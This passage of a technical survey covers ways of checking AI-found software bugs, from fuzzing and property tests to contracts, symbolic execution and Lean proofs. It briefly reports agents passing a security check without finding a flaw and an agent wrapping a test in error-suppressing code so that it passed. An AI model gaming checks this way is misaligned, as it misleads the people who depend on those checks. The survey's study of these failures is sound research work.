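If 5% of candidates are real, the odds that a candidate is real are 1 to 19 before the check. The ratio a/b is about 4.4 for the Claude version and 15 for the Codex version, so the odds improve to 4.4 to 19 and 15 to 19. For 90% of accepted candidates to be real, the ratio would have to be 171. A check that confirms 65% of real bugs could then accept only about one false candidate in 265. A test with 96 false reports is too small to establish such a low rate, because even a check that rejected all 96 could plausibly accept up to 3% of false candidates in the long run.

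Dolan-Gavitt argues in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* that models cannot yet be trusted to validate their own findings. At XBOW, the security company where Dolan-Gavitt works, the agent supplies evidence and an ordinary program decides whether it is good enough. To test for flaws that expose private data, the company hides a long random string where an outsider should not be able to read it. An agent has almost no chance of guessing the string, so returning it is good evidence of a breach. For some suspected database flaws, the agent supplies two requests that should cause different delays, and the program sends them and measures the times.

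These checks have gaps as well. Agents found ways to pass one of the browser checks without finding a flaw, in one case because the check did not examine the type of web address they supplied. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms but means missing more real vulnerabilities. Retrieving a hidden string also does not prove a breach, because the program may allow that access by design. Many home storage devices, for example, let their users read any file.

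### Checks that only read the code

Some systems test a candidate without running the program, by looking for code that contradicts it. In *VulAgent*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), each candidate consists of the conditions under which a vulnerability would occur and a path through the code that leads to it. The system uses one set of model calls to look for evidence against the conditions and another to look for safeguards that block the path.

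The paper gives a simplified example in which a function copies text into a fixed block of memory. The candidate bug is that the text might be too long for the block. VulAgent finds that an earlier function rejects any text longer than 256 characters, so it dismisses the candidate. But the example doesn't give the size of the block. Text of exactly 256 characters passes the length check and needs 257 bytes, because C adds a byte to mark the end. If the block holds 256 bytes, the bug is real. Running the program with a sanitizer and a 256-character input would show whether the text overflows the block.

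Wang and colleagues tested this kind of check on functions from before and after security fixes, and told the model which kind of vulnerability to look for. VulAgent reduced the false acceptance rate to 20%, compared with 49% when the model was simply asked for a verdict. The published scores imply that the share of real vulnerabilities it recognised also fell, from 73% to 43%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62% to 61%, and the ratio a/b rose only from 1.5 to 2.1. That is well below ANYPoC's ratios, but the comparison is unfair because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and the test is hard, since a repaired function looks very much like the faulty original.

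Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tried to replace their manual review with an AI judge. They had reviewed 848 suspected flaws in agent skills by hand and found that 315 (37%) were real. When given only the lines around each suspected flaw, the judge had a precision of 60% and a recall of 91%. When given the whole function, its precision rose to 67% and its recall fell to 64%. By these figures, the judge with more context rejected about 90 more false candidates, but also about 85 more real flaws.

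The AI judge did much better on another kind of flaw, skills that print a password or other secret. Only 22 of 433 suspected cases were real, yet the judge's precision was between 81% and 89%, and it missed five or six of the 22. These figures imply that it accepted only about two to four of the 411 false cases, which puts a/b at roughly 80 or more. The question is often narrow, such as whether the code prints the secret itself or only its name, and the nearby lines may be enough to answer it. This suggests that reading can be a very good check when the relevant code is in view.

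Running the code can also miss real flaws. Li and colleagues triggered 21 of 22 suspected flaws in skills' own code with test programs written for each skill, but they chose those cases partly to cover different kinds of flaw, so the result doesn't estimate recall. In their test with a live agent, 70 of the 200 skills had a real flaw, and the test command reached it in only 10 of those 70. In some of the others, a missing software package stopped the skill before it reached the flaw, or the agent never passed the command on.

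### Crashes caused by an unrealistic test driver

To test one function inside a large program, a developer often writes a *test driver*, a small program that prepares some data and calls the function directly. Fuzzing tools can then run the driver. A driver can test functions that are hard to reach through the program's normal entry points, but it may call them in ways the real program never would.

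*FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LibRaw, a library that reads camera files. Its function `crxDecodePlane` expects the address of a complete image record. An AI-written driver instead gave it a block of random bytes, sometimes too small to hold one. The function treated the bytes as a record, read outside the block and crashed. If every real caller supplies a valid record, the crash is not evidence of a bug in LibRaw.

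Other cases are harder to spot. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver for libaom, a video library, that could choose between two image formats but always reserved memory for the smaller one. When it chose the larger format, the sanitizer reported an invalid read several calls deep inside the library, which looks just like a library bug. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) found that such reports have already made open-source maintainers wary of AI-written drivers.

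OSS-Fuzz-Gen is a Google system in which models write drivers for open-source projects. In a run on 1,555 functions, the drivers caused 4,835 crashes, and the system classified 70% of them as false. Amusuo and colleagues added two agents to the system. One works out what a function requires before another model writes the driver, which reduced crashes by about 5%. The other checks whether crashes that the system attributed to the program could happen when the program starts from a normal entry point. It rejected 57% to 65% of those crashes, depending on the batch of functions.

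The second agent only reads code, and its conclusions were not very reliable. The researchers reviewed 20 of its analyses and judged 10 to be sound. When they ran it three times on each of 200 crashes, it reached the same conclusion all three times for 68% of them, and nearly all of those conclusions were rejections. The researchers did not measure how many real bugs the agent discarded.

FuzzAgent also inspects the values in memory when the program crashes, and looks up the rules that apply to them. In tests on 20 libraries, it attributed 128 crashes to library bugs, and Lyu and colleagues judged that 102 of these were real. Three earlier systems together attributed 844 crashes to library bugs, but only 10 of these were real. One of the three had a model judge each crash from the error report and summaries of the documentation, and 315 of its 316 findings were false. For 239 of the false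 findings, the facts needed to judge the crash were visible only while the program was running. FuzzAgent also writes its drivers more carefully, so better checking may not explain the whole improvement. Seven of the 21 bugs it found in libaom also occur when a user runs the library's own command-line tools, which is stronger evidence than a driver can give.

Sometimes even a full record of a crash isn't enough to determine whether the code has a bug. Amusuo and colleagues describe a function in FlexBuffers, a library for storing data, that reads the last two bytes of a block without checking that the block has two bytes. It crashed when a driver gave it a one-byte block. The agent rejected the crash because `flatc`, a program that uses the function, checks the length first. Another program might call the function without that check. Whether the function has a bug depends on whether its contract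 makes the function or its caller responsible for checking the length.

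## Testing code against a specification the AI has inferred

To catch a bug that causes no crash, such as a price rounded the wrong way, a test needs a statement of what the code should do. Most code comes with no such statement in a form a machine can check. Some systems therefore have a language model infer one from the function's name, its documentation or the code that calls it, and then search for inputs that violate it. A mistake in the inferred statement can cause a false alarm or hide a real bug.

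### Properties and contracts

A *property* is a rule that code should obey for every valid input. In *property-based testing*, a programmer writes down the property and describes the valid inputs, and a software library generates inputs in search of one that breaks the rule. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, illustrate this with a faulty sorting function:

```python
def qsort(xs):
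    if not xs: return []
    p = xs[0]
    return qsort([x for x in xs[1:] if x < p]) + [p] + \
           qsort([x for x in xs[1:] if x > p])
```

The function takes the first element, p, and puts the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it. It drops any other element equal to p. A programmer who tries [3, 1, 2] gets [1, 2, 3] and sees nothing wrong. A property test would require that, for every list of whole numbers, the output is in order and has the same elements as the input, including duplicates. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, tries many random lists, and when one fails it looks for a smaller one that also fails. Here it could reduce the failing list to [0, 0], for which the function returns [0].

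A *contract* belongs to a single function. It states what the function requires of its inputs (the precondition) and what it guarantees about its result (the postcondition). Take a function that splits a bill in whole cents:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder. A sensible contract requires the total to be at least 0 and the number of people to be at least 1. It guarantees one share per person, with shares that add up to the total. `split_bill(10, 3)` returns [3, 3, 3], which adds up to 9, so the function breaks this contract.

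### An agent that writes property tests

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers properties Python code should have and tests for them. The agent works out whether its target is a file, a module or a function, then reads the code and documentation and proposes properties. It is instructed to propose only properties supported by the code's comments, its documentation or the way other code uses it. It then writes Hypothesis tests and runs them. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the code or the test is at fault, and writes a bug report or revises the test.

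The agent also has to determine whether a passing test checks anything. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a blog post by the same researchers, describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed every error. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test exposed a bug.

The researchers ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 packages, and it wrote 984 bug reports. They had the model score the reports, drew 50 at random from the top 80%, and judged 28 of them (56%) valid. Only 16 (32%) were both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Validity was hard to judge. Before discussing their disagreements, the two reviewers had an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 21 reports with the highest scores, 18 were valid.

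The agent cost $5.56 per report, from which Maaz and colleagues estimate $9.93 per valid bug. The true cost per valid bug was probably higher, because they applied the sample's 56% validity rate to all 984 reports, and the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth.

They reported five bugs, and maintainers merged fixes for three. One was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, which the distribution doesn't contain. Another was in a function that cuts a dictionary into chunks. The agent tested whether the chunks could be put back together and found that the function kept returning the first chunk.

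One of the five reports was wrong. The agent had assumed that a function named `easter` always returns a Sunday, but for some years in the Julian calendar it does not. The maintainers replied that this was intended, though they agreed it was confusing.

### The same method with newer models

These results come from a 2025 model run only on Python packages. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the GCC compiler and OpenSSH, and reported 180 bugs. Maintainers have confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and the other 68 are pending. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new, and 23 of those have been fixed. Other people had already reported the remaining 44, but too recently for the model to have seen the reports in training. Only 24 of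 the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors.

Filtering is a large part of why so few reports were rejected. Another agent discarded false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced every remaining candidate before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 unfiltered test failures, only 9 were real bugs. That rate is not comparable with the 56% from 2025, which covers only reports that the agent had already chosen to write.

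One of the new bugs was in cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day of the week starting from Sunday (Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday). The agent turned the manual's rules into a 92-line program and compared that program's output with cronie's list of upcoming runs. For a period that began on a Sunday, cronie's list wrongly included midnight on Monday.

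Some documented behaviour is hard to test because the program never displays it. Cronie's manual explains which lines of a schedule file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't print how it has read a given line. Cronie accepts at most 1,000 settings, so the agent put 1,000 settings before the line it was testing. If cronie then reported an error, it had read the line as another setting.

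To measure recall, Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. The models found between 42% and 83% of the bugs when told to write property tests. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81%, but when given an open-ended request instead, it tended to stop after exposing a single bug. The researchers chose bugs that a property test can reveal, so these figures overstate what the method would find among ordinary bugs. A property-testing agent had low recall on PROBE's bugs, which maintainers had fixed in the normal course of work.

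People can also steer the agents as they work. In *Ephyra* (2026), researchers ran interactive sessions in which coding agents wrote properties and input generators for six open-source systems. The sessions led to 167 confirmed bugs, 63 of them in SQLite. Some of the properties came from earlier research on database testing, so the agents did not have to infer all of them.

### Symbolic execution on whole web applications

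Random inputs can miss a bug that only a few unusual values trigger. Symbolic execution can work out those values, but a tool such as CrossHair, which does this for Python, needs a contract to check and must be able to run the function. Most functions in a web application use a database, and a real database cannot run a query on a symbol that stands for many values at once.

Granberry and colleagues, whose system found the Superset bug, had agents supply both the contracts and a model of the database. Their system has five stages:

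1. Agents read the application's database definitions and write stand-ins for its database calls. A stand-in returns a symbol limited to values that the database would accept. If the database forbids negative prices, for example, the symbol stands for any price of zero or more.
2. An agent writes a contract for each function, using its name, types, comments and callers to work out what it is meant to do. It also notes any function that already looks wrong.
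3. CrossHair searches for inputs that break the contracts. This stage uses no language model.
4. A separate agent examines each finding and decides whether the fault is in the application, the contract or the stand-in database.
5. For each bug judged real, an agent writes a *unit test*, which calls the unmodified function directly. If the bug appears, the agent then tries to trigger it *end to end*, through a public entry point of the running application with a real database.

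The researchers ran the system with Claude Opus 5.5 on 11 open-source web applications with 1.16 million lines of code, and the system wrote contracts for 5,406 functions. CrossHair alone could execute 243 of them (4.5%). When the researchers also started each application's web framework, as the application's test suite does, the number rose to 1,595 (29.5%). With everything the agents wrote in stage 1, it reached 4,394 (81%). The study doesn't show how much each part of stage 1 contributed.

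CrossHair reported violations in 2,113 functions, but only 241 led to a real bug. Another 1,281 were false alarms, many caused by a stand-in for the database that returned data the real one could never contain. Most of the rest were errors in the tool.

The system found 1,050 bugs that a unit test reproduced, and 920 of these also appeared end to end. CrossHair found only 221 of the 1,050. The agent had noticed the other 829 in stage 2, while it was writing contracts. Having to state what a function should do seems to help a model spot bugs, even before any tool checks the contract.

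### Compared with reading the code

Granberry and colleagues compared these results with those of their code-reading system, which used the same model on the same files. They wrote the same kinds of tests for the code-reading system's reports, except in functions where the symbolic execution system had already reproduced a bug.

| | Contracts and symbolic execution | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|
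| Bugs reproduced | 1,050 | 1,824 |
| Bugs the other method missed | 312 | 1,086 |
| Share of tests that show a crash | 56% | 29% |
| Share of tests that show a wrong output | 30% | 57% |
| Judged real in a blind review | 72% of 50 | 70% of 50 |
| Estimated cost, with tests | at least $2,821 | about $1,637 |

Reading the code found more bugs for less money, including more of the wrong outputs that contracts are supposed to catch. The bugs CrossHair found were mostly crashes on missing values, empty text, odd characters and malformed input.

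Of the 312 bugs that reading missed, the agent had noticed 239 while writing contracts, and CrossHair found the other 73. CrossHair found only 45 bugs that neither reading nor writing contracts had revealed, about 2% of the 2,136 bugs that the two methods found in total. One was in Zulip, a chat application that passes each new password to a strength checker, which rejects anything over 100 characters. Zulip's API sets no such limit, so a 108-character password causes a server error.

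If both methods reported a bug in the same function, the researchers counted it as shared without checking that it was the same bug. The overlap between the methods is therefore uncertain, and reading may have missed more than 312 bugs.

For the blind review, one of the researchers judged 50 bugs from each method without knowing which method had found them. The methods scored about the same. The reviewer judged 82% of the bugs reproduced end to end to be real, but only 4 of the 18 reproduced in a unit test alone. Like an unrealistic test driver, a unit test can give a function data that the application never would. No maintainer took part in the review, but when the researchers checked 45 of their high-ranked bugs against the latest code, they found that maintainers had independently fixed 22.

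### Four ways a contract can be wrong

A contract can require too much or too little of either the inputs or the result. Three of these four mistakes tend to become obvious. The table shows each mistake for `split_bill`, where a correct contract would expose the missing cent.

| Mistake | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition allows too much | Any number of people, including 0 | The tool reports a division by zero. If no caller ever passes 0, this is a false alarm, and the auditor can trace it to the contract. |
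| The precondition allows too little | The total must divide evenly | The function meets its guarantee for every allowed input. But if a caller passes 10 and 3, the tool reports that the caller has broken the contract. |
| The postcondition promises too much | Everyone pays at least 1 cent | The tool reports a total of 2 cents among 3 people. No correct function could satisfy this, so the auditor can again blame the contract. |
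| The postcondition promises too little | The list has one share per person | Every allowed input satisfies the contract, and the tool reports nothing. |

The last mistake goes unnoticed because the contract has no condition on the sum, so the function passes even though the cent is still missing. Property tests have the same weakness. If a test of the faulty `qsort` checks only that the output is in order, every list passes, including the ones that lose elements.

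A false alarm takes time to check, but it gives an auditor a counterexample to examine, while a weak guarantee produces none. Granberry and colleagues therefore treat their 1,050 bugs as a lower bound and give no figure for recall. One way to uncover a weak guarantee is to break the function on purpose and see whether the check still passes. For example, the contract in the last row is weak because it would still hold if `split_bill` returned a list of zeros.

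The tool detects the second mistake only if it analyses a caller that passes one of the excluded inputs. Otherwise the contract hides the bug, just as a weak guarantee does.

### Checking a program one function at a time

CrossHair needs contracts written as code, which limits what they can express. FM-Agent, a system that Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) describe in *FM-AGENT*, writes them in plain English and has a language model judge whether the code satisfies them. It borrows its structure from Hoare logic, a method of proving programs correct. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the code C runs, Q is true afterwards. Two such statements can be joined:

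if {P} F₁ {R} and {R} F₂ {Q}, then {P} F₁; F₂ {Q}.

Contracts make it possible to check a large program in small pieces, because the check of each function can assume that the functions it calls meet their contracts. In FM-Agent, though, a model judges every step, so the result is not a proof.

One of the researchers' examples is a function from a C compiler that Anthropic had Claude write. It decides whether a word is one of C's reserved keywords. To save time, it immediately rejects any word whose first character is not among 16 listed characters. The list omits "n", so the compiler fails to recognise the keyword `nullptr`. FM-Agent deals with the function in three steps:

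1. It writes the contract, starting from the functions at the top of the program and working down, so that each function's callers have contracts before it does. The callers here need the function to recognise every keyword in the C standards.
2. The model goes through the code block by block and writes down what must be true after each block. At the quick rejection, it knows only that the first character is not on the list. This doesn't imply that the word is not a keyword, so the rejection becomes a candidate.
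3. The model writes an input for the whole program, in this case a short C program that uses `nullptr`, and runs it. It has ten attempts to trigger the bug. If they all fail, FM-Agent doesn't report the candidate.

The second step depends on how well the model predicts what small pieces of code do. Ding and colleagues tested this on 444 runs of short functions, most with loops, and the model predicted 438 results correctly.

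When several functions call the same one, FM-Agent has to merge their expectations. If caller i ensures Pᵢ beforehand and relies on Qᵢ afterwards, the basic rule is

P = P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ, and Q = Q₁ and Q₂ and … and Qₙ.

Taken literally, this rule can demand too much. Suppose a function returns its input unchanged. One caller passes positive numbers and relies on a positive result, while another passes negative numbers and relies on a negative one. The merged contract would require a result that is both positive and negative. A safer rule would tie each guarantee to its own condition, so that Q₁ must hold only when P₁ did. In practice the model writes the merged contract in English and can resolve such conflicts, but it may do so incorrectly.

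FM-Agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked four systems that coding agents had written, totaling 8,549 functions and 277,000 lines. In about two days, it reported 522 bugs: 339 in a compiler, 141 in a machine-learning library, 23 in an operating system and 19 in a database engine. Developers had already tested at least three of the four systems.

It is less clear how many of the 522 bugs are real. For the compiler and the database, FM-Agent can compare results with those of an established program, such as GCC or DuckDB, which is a good oracle. Where no such program exists, it compares the result with its own inferred contract. If that contract is wrong, FM-Agent can confirm a bug that isn't there. The researchers do not report a manual review of the bugs or say how many the developers have accepted.

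### When the specification copies the bug

An inferred specification may describe what the code does, including its mistakes. When Ding and colleagues had a model write a contract for the keyword function from its code alone, the model wrote that the function rejects any word whose first character is not among the 16, a contract that the faulty function satisfies.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which models wrote tests for individual functions. The tests detected 25% of faults in general, but only about 14% when the models had worked from the faulty code.

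FM-Agent's safeguard is to rely on a function's callers. To test this, Ding and colleagues ran a version that wrote contracts from the code alone. On the compiler, it found 57 bugs instead of 339. But that version also skipped the block-by-block reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the callers contributed. Functions at the top of a program have no callers, so FM-Agent writes their contracts from general knowledge and the code itself. And when one model has written both a function and its callers, both may be based on the same misunderstanding.

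An AI can also infer what code is meant to do from its documentation. Naziri and colleagues estimate that 78% of the properties their agent tested came from documentation and 14% from code. In the software that runs language models, the share from code was 38%. Documentation can be out of date, but a specification inferred from it is less likely to repeat a mistake in the code than one inferred from the code itself.

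A model that sees faulty code while writing tests for it tends to treat the fault as intended, and the strictest safeguard is to hide the code from it. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, did this with small Python functions and found that hiding the code was not enough without a written specification. The model's tests caught 27 of 30 bugs when it had a specification, but only 2 when it had just a brief description of the task and made its own plan, because it then had to guess what should happen in unusual cases. The researchers had picked tasks with many such cases, and the specification made no difference on eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm.

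Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, tried a compromise on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written product requirements. Their agent had to write properties from the requirements before it could open the code, and then used the code to find inputs likely to break those properties. They compared it with a version of Maaz and colleagues' agent that saw only the code, using Claude Opus 5 for both. Their agent found 126 bugs and the code-only agent found 113, but only 70 bugs were found by both. An AI reviewer made these counts without knowing which agent had written which test, and the researchers agreed with its verdicts on the 25 bugs they checked by hand.

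In an application for sharing source code, two people who saved changes at the same moment could both receive confirmation even though only one change survived. The requirements state that the history only grows, so the first agent tested for this flaw. The second agent also tested simultaneous actions, but only for operations where the code's comments said these were handled. The faulty operation had no comments, so the agent did not test it in this way.

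Both agents found a bug in a chat application that had two copies of the rule about who may remove a member. The copies differed on whether members of equal rank may remove each other, which the requirements allow. An agent without the requirements could see the contradiction but could not tell which copy was right, and the repair it suggested would have changed the correct one.

The requirements also have gaps. In an events application, the sign-up form checked a username as typed, but the program converted some unusual characters before storing it. A person whose username contained one of those characters could register and then be unable to log in. The requirements didn't include this conversion. Only the agent that worked from the code found the bug, because it noticed that the two steps treated the username differently.

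## Counterexamples and proofs checked by a proof assistant

A test covers only the inputs that someone tries, and a model's judgement about the rest can be wrong. A proof assistant can settle a claim about infinitely many cases. Someone first translates the claim into the assistant's language, a step called *formalization*. A person or a model then writes a proof in that language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. Most of the systems below use a proof assistant named Lean, and Isabelle is an older one.

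### What the kernel guarantees

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the assistant's axioms, the basic assumptions behind all its mathematics. For example, this Lean code disproves the earlier claim that the formula n² + n + 41 always gives a prime:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  intro h
  have h40 := h 40
  norm_num at h40
```

The first line states that the formula does not give a prime for every natural number n. The other three lines prove this by assuming that it does, applying that assumption to 40 and calculating that the result is not prime, which is a contradiction. The kernel rejects the proof if any step is invalid, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. A reader still needs to check that the first line states the intended claim, and that the proof adds no axioms of its own and never uses `sorry`, a keyword that skips a step.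 Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, writes in *Lean* (2026) that other programs can check the same proofs independently.

A proof assistant does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for them. The statement "n − 1 < n for every n" is true for the integers but fails for Lean's natural numbers at n = 0. Someone who means the integers but writes the statement for natural numbers gets a valid counterexample to a statement they did not intend.

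### Hard to find, easy to check

A polynomial map takes a point (x, y, z) and calculates a new point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its *Jacobian determinant*, calculated from the map's partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The Jacobian conjecture, proposed in 1939, is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the first. According to SciTechDaily, many mathematicians have claimed proofs, but each contained a subtle error.

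In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader has to verify two properties:

1. The Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number at every point. Here it is −2.
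2. Two different points go to the same place. Here (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can reverse this, because it would have to send one point back to two.

Checking the second property takes a few minutes of arithmetic. For f₃ at the second point, for example, 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. To check the first, a reader writes out nine derivatives and expands the determinant, and every term containing x, y or z cancels. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz proved both properties in Isabelle within days of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

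It is easy to find a map with either property alone, but hard to find one with both. The map (x², y, z) merges points, but its determinant is 2x, which varies. The map (x, y + x², z) has determinant 1, but subtracting x² reverses it, so it never merges points. The three polynomials in Alpöge's map have degrees 7, 6 and 4. Polynomials of those degrees can have up to 239 terms in total, and almost any choice of coefficients gives a determinant that varies.

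*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) explains why this map works. The map builds on another one that follows the tangent lines of a curve. Several tangents pass through a typical point, so the tangent-line map sends different points to the same point. A change of variables then cancels the varying part of the determinant. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

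### Automatic counterexample finders

Proof assistants have long had tools for finding counterexamples. Lean's Plausible tries random values, much as Hypothesis does for Python. Isabelle's Nitpick turns a statement into constraints and uses a solver to search small finite cases.

Both work best when a computer can calculate whether the statement holds in a given case. Either could plausibly refute the claim about n² + n + 41. They are less suited to the false claim that every continuous function is differentiable, which *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions. The absolute value function |x| is a counterexample because its graph has a corner at 0. No finite number of calculations can establish that |x| is continuous everywhere, so someone has to find the function and then prove that it is continuous everywhere but not differentiable at 0. Random testing also does badly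 when few values satisfy a theorem's assumptions.

### Training a model to disprove

Language models can propose such functions, but few collections of false statements exist to train them on. Li and colleagues made one by removing assumptions from true theorems. Take the theorem that every prime greater than 2 is odd. Without the condition "greater than 2" it is false, and the counterexample is 2. In general, the method starts with a theorem of the form

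for every x, if H₁(x) and H₂(x), then C(x).

It drops H₁, and the task becomes to prove that

there is an x for which H₂(x) is true and C(x) is false.

The researchers produced 575,039 problems from 321,929 theorems, many of which were intermediate steps in proofs written by models. Some problems have no solution, because a theorem may still be true without the assumption the researchers removed.

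One small model, Qwen3 8B, reasons in ordinary language and proposes a value for x. Another, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, writes a Lean proof that the value works, and Lean checks it. The researchers repeatedly retrained both models on their successes. They also gave 20% credit for a proof that the value violates H₁, as every counterexample must. In the example about primes, 1 would earn this partial credit because it is not greater than 2, but it is not a counterexample because it is not prime. Partial credit raised the share of held-out problems solved in one attempt from about 43% to 49%.

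The researchers compared the trained pair with nine other models on three sets of problems. The table gives the number solved.

| Source of the problems | Problems | Trained pair, 1 attempt | Best other model, 1 attempt | Trained pair, 9 attempts | Best other model, 9 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks of counterexamples | 1,058 | 222 | 127 | 302 | 224 |
| Steps in machine-written proofs | about 3,000 | 213 | 144 | 295 | 234 |
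| Machine translations of true theorems | about 3,000 | 174 | 111 | 313 | 249 |

The last two sets are closest to proof review, since a counterexample there reveals a false step or a bad translation. But the scores do not measure recall, because nobody knows how many of the statements are false. The models are small and date from 2025, so current ones would probably solve many more.

Most of the improvement came from better proof writing. On the textbook problems, retraining only the model that proposes values raised the one-attempt score from 14.1% to 15.2%, while retraining only the model that writes proofs raised it to 19.1%. But the proof-writing model sometimes did not use the proposed value, so it may also have found some counterexamples itself.

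### Leaving the proof to a fixed program

If proof writing is the bottleneck, a scaffold can be designed so that the model doesn't have to do it. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Trivet, which checks compiler optimizations. LLVM is a widely used toolkit for building compilers. An LLVM optimization replaces a piece of code with a faster version, which must give the same result whenever the original's result is well defined.

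To refute an optimization, Trivet goes through three steps:

1. A model proposes specific input values and, where the optimization is meant to work for numbers of any size, a specific size in bits.
2. An ordinary program inserts these into a ready-made Lean proof, which assumes that the optimization is correct and applies that assumption to the proposed values.
3. Lean calculates both results. If they break the rule, the assumption is false and the kernel accepts the refutation. Otherwise the model sees Lean's error message and tries again, up to five times in total.

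In one case, the model proposed two-bit and three-bit numbers. The original code returned 0, but the replacement shifted a two-bit number by two places. LLVM treats the result of such a shift as *poison*, a marker for a meaningless value, so the optimization was wrong.

At the same time, another part of Trivet tries to prove that the optimization is correct. Either part can settle whether it is, whereas failing to trigger a bug by running a program does not settle whether the bug exists.

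Liao and colleagues tested Trivet with GPT-5.5 on 74 correct and 74 incorrect optimizations. It proved all of the correct ones and refuted 73 of the incorrect ones. Without Trivet's fixed program, the model had to write whole proofs itself and refuted 49 of the 60 loop-free incorrect optimizations, while Trivet refuted all 60. On the 49 that both refuted, the average cost was $3.15 without the fixed program and $0.08 with it.

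The only flaw Trivet missed was in an optimization that replaced a loop with a multiplication. The loop starts with a total of 0 and adds x to it n times, and the replacement calculates x × n. If n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never runs and the result is 0, but the multiplication gives poison. The model never proposed these values, so Lean could not confirm the flaw.

An older solver-based tool, Alive2, is much faster on many simple cases. It refuted 29 of 30 incorrect loop-free optimizations for fixed-size numbers, typically in a tenth of a second. Trivet refuted all 30 but typically took 46 seconds. Alive2 cannot handle optimizations meant to work for numbers of any size, which made up half the test. Trivet's verdicts depend on a description of LLVM in Lean, which the researchers had to extend. If that description is wrong, the kernel will still accept proofs based on it.

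### When a step resists formalization

Ordinary proofs leave out details that the author considers obvious. In Lean, someone has to supply them, and when a proof gets stuck, Lean displays what remains to be proved. Sometimes this can be proved only with an assumption that the author never stated, which suggests where to look for a counterexample.

The Machine Herald (2026) reports that Tooby-Smith found an error in a 2006 physics paper while formalizing it. The paper gave a condition that was supposed to guarantee that a physical system is stable. Tooby-Smith constructed an unstable system that meets the condition and verified the counterexample in Lean.

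*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that formalizes research papers with help from their authors. On one paper about neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

Failure to formalize a step is, by itself, only weak evidence that the step is wrong. The model may not have found the proof in time, Lean's library may lack a definition, or the translation into Lean may be wrong. When GPT-5.5 had to write whole proofs for 60 correct loop-free optimizations, it failed to prove 13 of them within the two-hour limit, but Trivet later proved all 13 correct.

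Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, released 50 theorem statements for others to prove in Lean. By October 2, 2026, ten still had no accepted proof. This is little reason to doubt those theorems, since some results in the collection depend on a classification whose proof takes more than ten thousand pages.

A disproof is far more informative than a failure to follow an argument. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard makes this point in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a blog post about an AI-written proof that another AI was checking. The second AI proved that one argument was wrong. Buzzard had read the same passage without noticing the error, which was a bad description of a standard construction that he could correct. A reviewer who tries to prove both a step and its negation may get a definite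 answer, but if both attempts fail, the step remains undecided.

### Statements that mean something else

Browning and colleagues measured how often experts mistranslate statements. They spent ten months formalizing the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and reviewed each translation by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the translations. The prompt included suggestions to test special cases and to look for a surprisingly easy proof or disproof, either of which would point to a bad translation.

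| Result of the AI audit | Theorems, of 50 |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |
| Assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |
| Mistake in the Lean translation | 11 |

The experts had therefore missed mistakes in 22% of their own translations. The missing assumptions in the papers were mostly trivial, but without them the theorems are false. One theorem requires a positive number to be no larger than a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ = 1 because log 1 is 0. The audit may also have missed problems in some of the 32, although nobody had reported any more when the researchers wrote their paper.

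If the kernel later accepts a proof of the translated theorem, that rules out translation mistakes that would make the theorem false. The translation may still be too weak, just as faulty code can satisfy a contract that requires too little.

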